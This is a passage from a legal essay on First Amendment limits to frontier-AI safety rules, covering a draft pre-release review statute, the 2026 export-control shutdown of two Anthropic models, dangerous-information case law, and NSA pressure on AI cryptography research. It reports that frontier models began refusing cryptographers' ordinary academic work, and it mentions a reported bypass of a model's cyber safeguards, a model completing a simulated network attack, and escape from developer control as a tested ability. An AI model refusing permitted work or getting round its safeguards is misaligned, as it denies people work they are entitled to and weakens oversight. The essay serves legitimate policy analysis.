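2. The secretary may object only if the model shows one of three abilities in published tests: breaking into a well-defended network without human help, escaping its developer's control, or giving an untrained person working help with a listed biological or chemical weapon.
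3. The 30 days start when the developer hands over the model and its own test results. If the secretary has not gone to court by the thirtieth day, the developer may release the model.
4. In court, the secretary must prove the objection. The judge can hear dangerous details in private.
5. The release waits for at most 14 more days while the judge decides. After day 44 the developer may go ahead unless the secretary has won.

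A judge might still think 30 days is too long. In *United States v. Thirty-Seven Photographs* (1971), the Supreme Court gave customs officials 14 days to go to court after seizing allegedly obscene pictures and gave the trial court 60 days to decide. The redraft allows less time in total but more time before a judge is involved. The government could answer that an official can look through a set of photographs in minutes, while testing a frontier model takes weeks. It could also cite *Thomas*, where Chicago had 28 days. Ruling within 14 days is demanding but possible, since the Pentagon Papers case went from the first newspaper article to a Supreme Court decision in 17 days.

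The weapons test is the weakest part because it examines what the model tells people. Congress should make it severable, so a court could strike it down and leave the tests for hacking and escape in force.

Published tests, equal treatment and written reasons would improve almost any review and reduce safety very little, but moving the burden of proof would reduce it much more. If government scientists put the chance at 30 per cent that a new model would give a novice real help with a pathogen, a rule like the one for drugs would make the developer wait, because it would have failed to show that its model was safe. Under the redraft, the secretary would have to prove that such help was more likely than not. He would lose, and the model would go on sale. Congress could reduce the problem by making him prove only a "substantial risk" of such help. *Holder* offers some support for that, but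 a judge who followed Stewart's test would want much more certainty.

Because of the deadline, if four companies submit models in the same week and the agency has staff to test only two, the others may be released untested. Fixed tests will also miss dangers that nobody thought of when writing them. The secretary could return with new evidence after a release. This would help if the model ran on the company's own servers, because the company could still switch it off, but not if the weights had been published.

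That supports a longer wait before an open-weight release, perhaps 60 days. But the people who publish weights include researchers sharing their work with colleagues, and they have a better claim to be engaged in speech than a company selling access through an API. The longest delay would therefore fall on some of the developers with the strongest First Amendment case.

Congress doesn't have to accept these drawbacks until a court requires it to. It could put the burden of proof on developers and add a fallback clause, under which the stricter procedure takes effect if a court holds that *Freedman* applies. It did something similar in a 1985 budget law, whose fallback procedure took effect after the Supreme Court struck down the main one. A fallback would not fix a standard as loose as "unreasonable risk", so the law would have to include the published tests from the beginning.

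## What happened when the US government cut off two released models in June 2026?

In June 2026 the Commerce Department took two frontier models off the market, although Congress had passed no law for stopping unsafe models. It used its Export Administration Regulations, which Daniel Bernstein had challenged in the 1990s.

### Eighteen days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems.

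At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. From then on, the company needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to the Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

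Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Lutnick apparently wanted this outcome. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #3* quotes a Wall Street Journal account of a phone call that evening. When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the order meant the company couldn't "have the model out", Lutnick answered, "That's the point."

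Officials were reacting to a reported way to bypass Fable's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. The administration considered the problem serious, while Anthropic considered it minor. The two sides also disagreed about how the order came about. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) reports a claim by David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, that officials first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases.

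The shutdown also affected people who were trying to make the models safer. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access to the models while evaluating them, The Next Web reported in *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

Anthropic sent staff to Washington, and daily talks followed. For two weeks, nobody outside the talks knew what would satisfy the government. At one point, prediction market prices implied about a 55 per cent chance that access would return by 1 July.

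Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that on 26 June Lutnick let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos again, in a letter that did not mention Fable. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable came back the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* says the department acted after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments. The company had trained a stricter filter, which it admitted would also flag harmless coding requests more often. It also promised officials expanded early access to future models that advance abilities relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power for joint research.

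### The export rules behind the letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of civilian technology that could also have military or intelligence uses. The department usually does this through public rules and a list of controlled items. It can act faster by privately sending one company an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires that company to get a licence for certain transactions, with no public notice or chance to comment.

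Commerce had often sent such letters to firms selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), those letters typically concerned specific customers, and broader public restrictions often followed. The letter to Anthropic covered every foreign national in the world, which Just Security calls unprecedented.

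The cutoff was also a poor match for the rules Lutnick cited. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a blog essay, notes that one of them concerns military-intelligence uses by users from a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick applied it to Canadians and Britons too, and did not identify any military-intelligence use. He also cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

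On 18 June, four House members, two from each party, questioned both grounds in their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked whether the department had followed the notice process that the statute requires for emerging technology, whether unrestricted models had the same capability, and who could decide to restore access. Three of the four soon backed bills of their own. Ted Lieu backed the AI Kill Switch Act, and Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin backed the FRONTIER Act.

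The letter applied to foreigners inside the United States through the "deemed export" rule. If a company in Ohio gives controlled source code to a visiting Indian engineer, the regulations treat this as an export to India. Citizens and lawful permanent residents don't count as foreign for this purpose.

The export rules do not cover published software. The Harvard essay describes this exclusion as protecting First Amendment values of free access to information, and says it gave Anthropic a plausible defence because so many people could use Fable. But Anthropic had published only access to the model, since the weights never left its control. The exclusion fits an open-weight model much better. If courts read it that way, the export rules will be weakest for open-weight models, which nobody can recall once they are released.

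### Is using a model remotely an export?

Letting someone abroad use a model is probably not an export under the current rules, though no court has decided. Sending the weights abroad would be an export if the rules control them, but someone who sends Fable a prompt from Toronto gets back only an answer, not the weights or the source code.

The Harvard essay cites the Commerce Department's explanation of a 2016 rule, in which the department said that potential access to technology is not a "release" of it. The department has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export regulations. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners using controlled technology remotely. Rozenshtein takes the bill as a sign that the existing rules do not clearly cover remote use.

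The government's best reply probably rests on distillation, in which a rival asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. If enough answers let a competitor copy much of what a model can do, access starts to look like a transfer of technology. The essay compares this to object code. A determined engineer can work backwards from a compiled program to something like its source, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. It is hard to see why a model that can be laboriously copied should be treated differently.

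Rozenshtein considers two narrower theories. The first, a control on model weights, would fit the law most cleanly, but it would reach only people who handle the weights, such as Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might be needed to fix the problem. The second treats individual answers as the export. The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some tools for cyberattacks are controlled, so an answer that helps a foreigner build such a tool might need a licence. This theory would justify blocking those answers, but it would justify blocking the whole model only if the company's filters didn't work, and whether they worked was in dispute.

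Treating answers as exports would also make the free-speech problem worse. Officials could describe a control on access to a machine as conduct regulation, but the export rules may not cover access. The rules may cover a control on information, but a court would then ask whether that control depends on the content of the answers. In *Karn*, the government argued that it cared only about what code can do. It could reuse that argument for a working hacking program, but less easily for an explanation in English.

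### A promise of no licensing

On 2 June, ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to design a voluntary testing scheme within 60 days. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests of models' hacking ability to decide which were capable enough to be covered. Developers could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

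Officials had considered a 90-day review, according to a legal note on Mondaq, and Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that some had talked publicly of an "FDA for AI". The final order seemed to rule that out, stating that nothing in "this section" authorised "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

Lutnick's letter did not technically break this promise. The disclaimer applied only to the section on testing, and a later section preserved agencies' existing legal powers, including the power to require export licences. But a developer reading the order on 2 June would hardly have expected to need a licence on 12 June.

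Critics therefore thought the order's promise had proved empty, since a company that skips a voluntary test has to consider what the government could do to it by other means. The Mondaq note warned that participation might become nearly mandatory in practice, because staying out would invite national-security scrutiny. Anthropic could not have protected itself by joining, since the agencies had until about the end of July to create the scheme. But the company said it had worked with the government to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the release.

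Mowshowitz collected several of these criticisms. Jessica Tillipman, an expert on government procurement law, argued that absolute discretion is not deregulation. Neil Chilson compared approval without standards to a beauty contest, in which companies compete to please the regulator, and thought it bad for both free speech and innovation. Other developers showed some sign of caution. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), which described an "ad hoc regulatory environment", noted that OpenAI initially released GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers. OpenAI may have had other reasons for the limited release.

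### The lawsuit

No court ruled on a First Amendment claim against the order. Anthropic negotiated, and the one known lawsuit came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. Legion relied on Fable and employed Canadian developers in Canada. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to set aside the order, calling the harm to its business "existential".

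According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) and the Administrative Procedure Act. MLex's summary does not mention the First Amendment. Legion did make a related argument that Fable counted as "informational materials", which IEEPA bars the President from targeting with the act's sanctions powers. This argument would have let a judge protect access to information without deciding whether a model is speech, but only if the government's order depended on IEEPA, and Lutnick had cited export law.

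Legion dropped the suit after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion.

Anthropic might have struggled to get a ruling if it had sued. The Export Control Reform Act exempts the department's decisions from the usual provisions for court challenges to federal agencies, though a judge can still hear constitutional claims. Mowshowitz guessed that Anthropic would probably win if a judge reached the merits, but he thought it would be very hard to get that far. Suing might also have ended the talks.

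People in the United States would have had the strongest First Amendment claims. American users could have relied on *Lamont*, the case about the *Peking Review*, to argue that the order cut them off from information they wanted. Foreigners living in the country also have free-speech rights, as the Supreme Court recognised in *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945). A 2020 decision held that foreign organisations operating abroad do not have these rights. The government could therefore have defended a ban on access from Moscow far more easily than one covering a French student in Boston. All of these claims would still have required a court to accept that the model's outputs are protected.

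### How much does this help the objectors?

The cutoff considerably strengthens the objectors' argument that government discretion is dangerous. Lutnick stopped two models without publishing a standard, giving detailed reasons, setting a deadline or going to a judge. If models are speech, that procedure fails nearly every requirement in *Freedman*, the film-censorship case. EFF made a similar complaint in its June post.

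The order also applied to only one company. Rozenshtein wrote that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had celebrated the move against Anthropic. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon made people suspicious, although courts have disagreed about that dispute. A California judge found "unlawful retaliation" in August (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*), but a divided appeals panel in Washington sided with the Pentagon (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*).

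Outsiders can't tell whether Lutnick acted out of spite or whether officials received an alarming warning and used the fastest tool they had, because the government never published its evidence. Even Mowshowitz, who thought the stated danger was nonsense, agreed that the White House needs to be able to take a model like Fable offline for a good reason and deserves some deference in an emergency.

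The settlement should worry civil libertarians too. After losing its best products for 18 days, Anthropic changed what its model would answer and promised officials early access to later models. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not use threats against private companies to suppress speech they dislike. A developer would find it hard to apply that rule here, since the government's stated concern was hacking, not opinions. But a government that can switch off a model at once could use the same leverage to influence how the model discusses the President, and might never have to put the demand in writing.

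The episode is much weaker evidence of whether a licensing statute with proper safeguards would survive. Lutnick's power resembled the mayor's in *Lakewood*, whereas a statute could provide written standards and a way to challenge decisions in court, as Chicago's park-permit rule did. The 18-day interruption was also shorter than a compulsory 30-day review would be, so its length isn't a strong argument against a statute.

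On the day of the shutdown, Anthropic repeated that officials should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Rozenshtein also concluded that if the federal government wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress must provide real standards and a defined process.

The episode even offers an argument against defeating every licensing bill. Just Security suggested that without broader safety rules, Commerce may have no option except one-off private directives. If so, developers would still face licensing without a statute, through letters like the one Anthropic received.

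A new statute would not by itself prevent such letters, because Commerce would keep its export powers unless Congress limited them. The drafters would have to avoid the gap in the June executive order and make the new procedure the only way to stop a model on safety grounds. Anthropic's October draft would have done roughly that. For emergencies, the drafters could still let an order take effect at once and expire after seven days unless a judge extended it. Under such a rule, Lutnick would have had to justify his order to a judge by 19 June.

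## When may the state restrict dangerous technical knowledge?

Officials cut everyone off from Fable and Mythos because of what some users might do with them. A narrower law would leave a model on the market and forbid only the answers that help someone build a weapon or break into a network. No court has ruled on such a law, but American judges have decided cases about dangerous instructions since the 1970s. They have usually let the state punish people who meant to help a criminal or knew they were helping one, but have been much less willing to let it suppress accurate information offered to the general public.

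### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small left-wing magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had no security clearance and had pieced the design together from public sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The magazine wanted to show that official secrecy was stifling debate about nuclear weapons. After the Energy Department saw a draft, the government sued to stop publication.

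The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which restricts all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons unless officials have declassified them. The restriction applies no matter who produced the data, so lawyers call such information "born secret". Anyone who passes it on commits a crime if they have reason to believe someone will use it to injure the United States or to benefit a foreign country. The government can also ask a judge for an injunction.

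In *United States v. The Progressive*, Judge Robert Warren granted an injunction against publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, since building the bomb takes a large industrial effort, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country build one sooner. He weighed the harm to free speech from wrongly stopping the article against the risk that wrongly allowing it might lead to a nuclear war, which no later ruling could undo. He concluded that the government had met Justice Stewart's test from the Pentagon Papers case.

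The magazine appealed. In September 1979, while the appeal was pending, a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by a programmer named Charles Hansen that contained much of the same information. The government abandoned the case, the appeals court dismissed it as moot, and *The Progressive* published the article that November. The injunction had delayed it by about six months.

*The Progressive* is a weak precedent because it was one trial judge's preliminary ruling, no higher court reviewed it, and it depended on a statute about a single technology. Congress has passed no equivalent "born secret" rule for pathogens or hacking techniques.

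Mark and Scher see the Atomic Energy Act as a model for classifying dangerous AI research. They note that physicists began keeping nuclear secrets before the government made them. In 1940, at the urging of Leo Szilard, scientists withheld several papers, including one showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists had measured graphite wrongly, rejected it and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. But Mark and Scher concede that classifying AI research would be a classic prior restraint, so the government would have to meet Stewart's test. That would be very difficult for most AI research, because a paper on training models more efficiently, for example, has thousands of harmless uses.

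### Teaching people to commit crimes

In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had talked at a rally about taking revenge on the government. The Court held that a state may forbid people to advocate lawbreaking only if they intend to produce imminent lawless action and are likely to succeed. The test fits a speaker urging on a crowd, but it fits technical instructions poorly, because a person can publish them without urging anyone to act. If courts applied the test to instructions, it would protect nearly all of them, because building a weapon usually takes far too long for its use to count as imminent.

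The publisher Paladin Press made that argument in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997). Paladin sold *Hit Man*, a book of detailed advice on contract killing. In 1993 James Perry, who had bought a copy, followed many of its instructions when he murdered a woman, her disabled eight-year-old son and the boy's nurse in Maryland. The woman's former husband had hired him in order to inherit the boy's $2 million legal settlement. The victims' families sued Paladin.

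A trial judge dismissed the suit under *Brandenburg*, but the Fourth Circuit reinstated it. The court held that someone who intentionally helps a murderer does not gain First Amendment protection by providing that help in a book. Paladin settled in 1999, paying the families several million dollars and withdrawing the book.

The limits of *Rice* matter more for AI than its outcome. To get a quick ruling, Paladin had conceded for the purposes of its motion that it intended the book to help criminals and knew they would use it. Few other publishers would concede this, and the court indicated that foreseeable misuse is normally not enough for liability. The Ninth Circuit had been more protective in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), holding that the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia had no duty to check its contents. Two people had become critically ill after relying on the book to decide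 which mushrooms to eat.

Congress followed a similar approach in 1999, when it passed a law on bomb-making instructions, 18 U.S.C. 842(p). The Justice Department had advised that such a law would need to take account of the speaker's state of mind to survive a First Amendment challenge. The statute covers explosives and weapons of mass destruction, including biological ones, and creates two offences:

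- teaching people how to make or use such a weapon, or distributing information about it, with the intent that someone use it for a federal crime of violence;
- giving that teaching or information to a particular person, knowing that this person intends to use it for such a crime.

A chemistry teacher who explains explosives to a class commits neither offence, even if a pupil later builds a bomb. Each offence carries a maximum sentence of 20 years. Prosecutors have used the law only occasionally, for example against Sherman Austin, whose anarchist website hosted a guide to explosives. He pleaded guilty and was sentenced to a year in prison, so his case did not test whether the law is constitutional.

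*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, a case about the ban on helping designated terrorist groups, required less of the government. The American activists in the case wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party how to use international law and petition the United Nations, and they lost by six votes to three. A person can break the law without wanting to support violence if they know that the group is designated or that it engages in terrorism. The majority reasoned that even peaceful help frees a group's resources for attacks and makes the group look more legitimate.

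But Chief Justice Roberts emphasised that the ban covered only work done for a group or under its direction. The activists could still say whatever they liked in public, and he said the Court was not suggesting that Congress could restrict independent speech in the same way. A company that knowingly sold a designated group access to its model would therefore be in serious legal trouble, but *Holder* offers little guidance on a company that answers an anonymous customer's question.

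### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams with US government funding, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, found ways to make H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. Ferrets catch flu much as people do, and H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. The teams submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. The government relayed the recommendation but did not order anyone to follow it. In January 2012 flu researchers agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. The journals were willing to remove the details if other scientists could still obtain them, but nobody could quickly work out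 who should receive them or who would decide.

After seeing revised manuscripts and new information, the board changed its mind in March 2012. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and twelve to six to publish Fouchier's, and both appeared in full within a few months. The Dutch government, however, made Fouchier obtain an export licence before he sent his final manuscript to *Science*, and he applied for it under protest and received it.

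No American court ruled on the dispute, so it sets no legal precedent, but it shows how much pressure the state can apply without a court ruling. The government had paid for the research, and it could attach conditions to future grants more easily than it could stop a journal from printing a paper. Grant conditions would give it little influence over a private AI company that pays for its own research.

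### When a model answers strangers

In most of these cases, a human speaker intended to help with a crime or knew whom he was helping. A chatbot answers millions of people, and its developer usually doesn't know who they are or what they want. The developer is more like the mushroom encyclopedia's publisher than Paladin, and it has normally tried to stop the model from helping criminals.

This makes it harder for a state to defend a law that punishes developers whenever a model's answer contributes to an attack. The requirement of intent or knowledge protects readers as well as speakers. Without it, a developer would have reason to make its model refuse innocent questions, just as the bookseller in *Smith v. California* had reason to stock fewer books. Prosecutors could not use 842(p) against a developer unless the developer intended the attack or knew what a particular user was planning.

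But a state could require developers to build in safeguards against a short list of weapons, whatever the developer intends, instead of punishing anyone for an answer. Courts consider state of mind mainly when deciding whether to blame somebody, and building safety rules apply regardless of the owner's intent. Unlike a book, a model can also answer follow-up questions and find the mistake in a user's plan, which is closer to the one-to-one teaching in the second part of 842(p) than to publishing a manual.

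The statute's distinction could guide the design of a law. Suppose two users ask a model the same question about a toxin, one just after writing that he wants to poison his neighbours and the other while revising for a pharmacology exam. A law requiring the developer to refuse and report the first user would fit the precedents well, because he has told the company what he intends. But it would catch only careless criminals, since a careful one would claim to be a student. To stop him, the law would have to block the answer for everyone, including real students, and none of the cases clearly allows that.

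The best argument for allowing such restrictions comes from the law professor Eugene Volokh. In *Crime-Facilitating Speech* (2005), he argued that the First Amendment should generally protect information that helps criminals, even when the speaker knows some listeners will misuse it. He made an exception for information that could cause extraordinarily serious harm, comparable to a nuclear attack or a plague, even if it also has lawful uses. Courts have not adopted this exception, although Judge Warren's reasoning was similar. If they did, a rule restricting information about mass-casualty weapons would have a good chance of being upheld, but a rule covering ordinary explosives or routine hacking would not.

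Rules that make AI developers liable for what users do are harder to defend when developers know nothing about those users. That same lack of knowledge makes rules requiring safeguards somewhat easier to defend, because a developer loses little if it can't explain nerve agents to strangers. Users' right to receive information is still an obstacle to both kinds of rule.

### How much do models add?

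A court would ask whether a safeguard prevents any harm. If the same instructions are in any university library, making a chatbot refuse to repeat them burdens users without protecting anyone. In its March 2024 comment on open-weight models, CDT therefore argued that officials should look at "marginal" risk, the danger that open models add beyond that of closed models and older technologies such as the internet. It called for more rigorous research into particular risks and warned against broad regulation based on speculative ones.

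That was a reasonable position at the time. In January 2024, RAND had reported on an exercise in which teams planned biological attacks, some with a language model and some with only the internet. RAND found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. CDT also conceded that openness might not make AI safer in the way it does ordinary software. Most people want security fixes and install them, but someone who wants a model's dangerous abilities will keep using the old version.

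By 2025 developers found the risk harder to dismiss. Anthropic ran a trial in which small groups spent up to two days planning how to acquire a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, while those who also had Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63 per cent. Anthropic released the model in May with stricter protections because it could not rule out that they were needed. In July OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology as a precaution, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

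Other tests measured knowledge. The Virology Capabilities Test (2025) consists of practical laboratory questions that are hard to answer by searching the web. OpenAI's o3 model got 44 per cent of them right, while expert virologists averaged 22 per cent on questions chosen to match their specialities. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that the best models had also overtaken PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work.

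Knowing what to do is only part of making a weapon. In a trial that the non-profit Active Site published in February 2026, 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks related to producing a virus. About 5 per cent of those with AI models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with nearly 7 per cent of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group with AI did somewhat better on most individual tasks, so the trial doesn't rule out a modest benefit. It also used models from mid-2025, which newer ones have surpassed.

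The evidence on hacking is stronger, partly because evaluators can let a model attempt a whole attack on a simulated network. The AI Security Institute found that by late 2025 models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, up from around a tenth in early 2024. In April 2026 it tested Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier version of one of the models that Commerce later restricted. It was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so a well-protected company would be harder to attack.

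These results refute the general claim that AI adds nothing to existing sources. But a legislature would still need evidence to support each particular rule. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's restriction on selling violent video games to children, partly because the state's studies did not prove that the games caused harm. The Court said that "ambiguous proof" would not suffice under strict scrutiny. A challenger to a biological-weapons rule would cite the Active Site trial, and the state would reply that it can't wait for better proof of a danger that might kill thousands of people. *Holder* supports that reply, because the Court there deferred to the government's predictions about national security. The state would need much less deference to defend a rule about autonomous hacking.

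The answer to CDT's question also depends on the release. An open model adds little risk if people can already download one that is at least as capable. But the first open model to match a strictly safeguarded closed model could add a great deal of risk, because anyone could remove the open model's safeguards.

### The NSA and the cryptographers

Cryptography is an unusual kind of dangerous knowledge because people make codes secure by trying to break them. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes for the US government, has tried several times to influence what outside researchers publish.

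In 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned a professional society that its members might break the arms-export rules by presenting papers on cryptography. Martin Hellman of Stanford, who had helped invent a new kind of encryption, presented his group's work anyway. The following year, Justice Department lawyers concluded that requiring a license under those rules to publish cryptographic ideas would be an unconstitutional prior restraint.

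The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, then sought an agreement. At his agency's request, the American Council on Education set up a group of academics and officials, which recommended a voluntary system in 1981. Authors would send their papers to the NSA, which could ask for changes. They would be free to refuse and publish anyway. One member, the computer scientist George Davida, dissented because he thought even voluntary review would damage research. The government had briefly put a secrecy order on his patent application in 1978.

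This kind of review was a fairly mild restraint, since an academic who ignored a request usually had little to lose. A company has more reasons to cooperate. In 1989 Xerox held back a paper on new encryption methods by its researcher Ralph Merkle after the NSA objected, but a reviewer passed it to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it online.

The NSA's advice has not always been disinterested either. In *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, Castro (2026) notes that the agency secretly influenced a federal standard for generating cryptographic keys, which officials withdrew after Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013. He also cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 plan to give the government access to encrypted communications. Matt Blaze, an outside researcher, found a serious flaw in it. These examples show why the public benefits when people outside the government can check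 its work.

### The request of late 2026

During 2026, AI companies told the NSA that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that this alarmed the agency, partly because China might steal the work, and that the administration asked the companies to pause. Sources quoted in *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters report, said that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, that Google's had nearly stopped in November, and that OpenAI had also paused.

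The request became public in early December. *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (Grubbs, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the NSA wanted any further work confined to small teams cooperating with the agency. On 8 December, Barrett (2026) reported in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the agency disputed accounts that it had asked for a pause.

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses did not affect the federal government's new standards for encryption that can withstand quantum computers, and they posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies had consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when". They were keeping their methods secret and adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks.

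The statement announced no pause and cited an argument against one by Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the theory of cryptography. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports closer coordination with security agencies and careful disclosure when a discovery threatens systems in use. But she argues against slowing discovery itself, because nobody can keep mathematics inside one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though she would have little to gain commercially from hiding real weaknesses.

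Her distinction between a delay and a ban also makes legal sense. A delay of a few months while banks replace a broken system has a specific purpose and ends when they finish, whereas a ban on looking for weaknesses has no natural end and leaves defenders unaware of flaws that a rival may find. Sources in the Reuters report said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones.

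The NSA was also considering further measures, which according to Geo News included security clearances for people in the industry who do sensitive cryptographic work, a first look for the agency at any significant finding, and limits on what commercial users can do. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) reports that the agency "directed" the companies to limit their research, but adds that its legal authority to do so is unclear.

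### When does a request become a restraint?

Officials may ask people not to publish something, and people may agree, but an implied threat can turn the request into an unlawful restraint. *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) concerned a Rhode Island commission that wrote to book distributors listing titles it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission could not ban books, but it thanked distributors in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it recommended prosecutions. A police officer usually visited afterwards to ask what they had done. The Supreme Court treated this as an unlawful system of prior restraint, because people do not lightly disregard officials' "thinly veiled threats".

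In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Court said judges should consider how an official worded a request, whether the official had power over the recipient, whether the recipient took the request as a threat, and whether the request mentioned consequences for refusing. Nobody has published the NSA's messages to the companies, so their wording can't be judged. The agency does not license AI models, but any company that received its request in October knew that the Commerce Department had taken two of Anthropic's models off the market for 18 days in June. VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and compares the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime". A company's lawyers could reasonably worry about the consequences of refusing.

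There is also evidence that the companies cooperated willingly. They reported the weaknesses themselves, and they have their own reasons not to help anyone break the encryption that protects their systems. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to make such decisions because of its strong interest in encryption. A company that agrees with a request has no First Amendment complaint.

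Other researchers might have a claim, but they would find it hard to bring. Grubbs, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, says that frontier models now refuse to help his colleagues with ordinary academic work they would have helped with weeks earlier. He accepts that the safety concerns are legitimate but fears that the restrictions could stifle independent research. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court held that people whose social-media posts had been removed during a government pressure campaign lacked standing to sue, because they had not shown that officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, were likely to cause future removals. A cryptographer whose chatbot refuses to help would face the same problem, since Anthropic and OpenAI present the new safeguards as their own.

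If the NSA's proposals became binding, the duty to show the agency a finding and wait for its permission to publish would be a prior restraint in the ordinary sense. The government could not defend that duty by arguing that model weights aren't speech, because the duty would cover papers that mathematicians write for one another. The government would probably have to meet Stewart's test for each paper, which would be difficult because the companies themselves have said that the known weaknesses pose no immediate threat.

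A clearance requirement could achieve much the same result less openly. People who receive clearances normally sign agreements that let the government review what they publish, and in *Snepp v. United States* (1980) the Supreme Court enforced such an agreement against a former CIA officer who had written a book about Vietnam. Snepp had agreed to review in return for access to the government's secrets, whereas a cryptographer at an AI company would be agreeing to it so that she could keep working on her own discoveries. Geo News reports that some non-American researchers fear the government could classify their work and then forbid them to see it. A court should be reluctant to treat the cryptographer's promise as voluntary if she could not legally do her job without making it.

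## Which safety measures do free-speech objections leave untouched?

A duty to clear mathematical papers with the NSA restricts speech, whatever the government calls it. Many other AI safety measures cover chip sales, data-centre security or orders for synthetic DNA, and a free-speech challenge to most of those would probably fail early. However, none of them stops a developer from publishing the weights of a dangerous model, which is a large gap.

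### How courts separate conduct from expression

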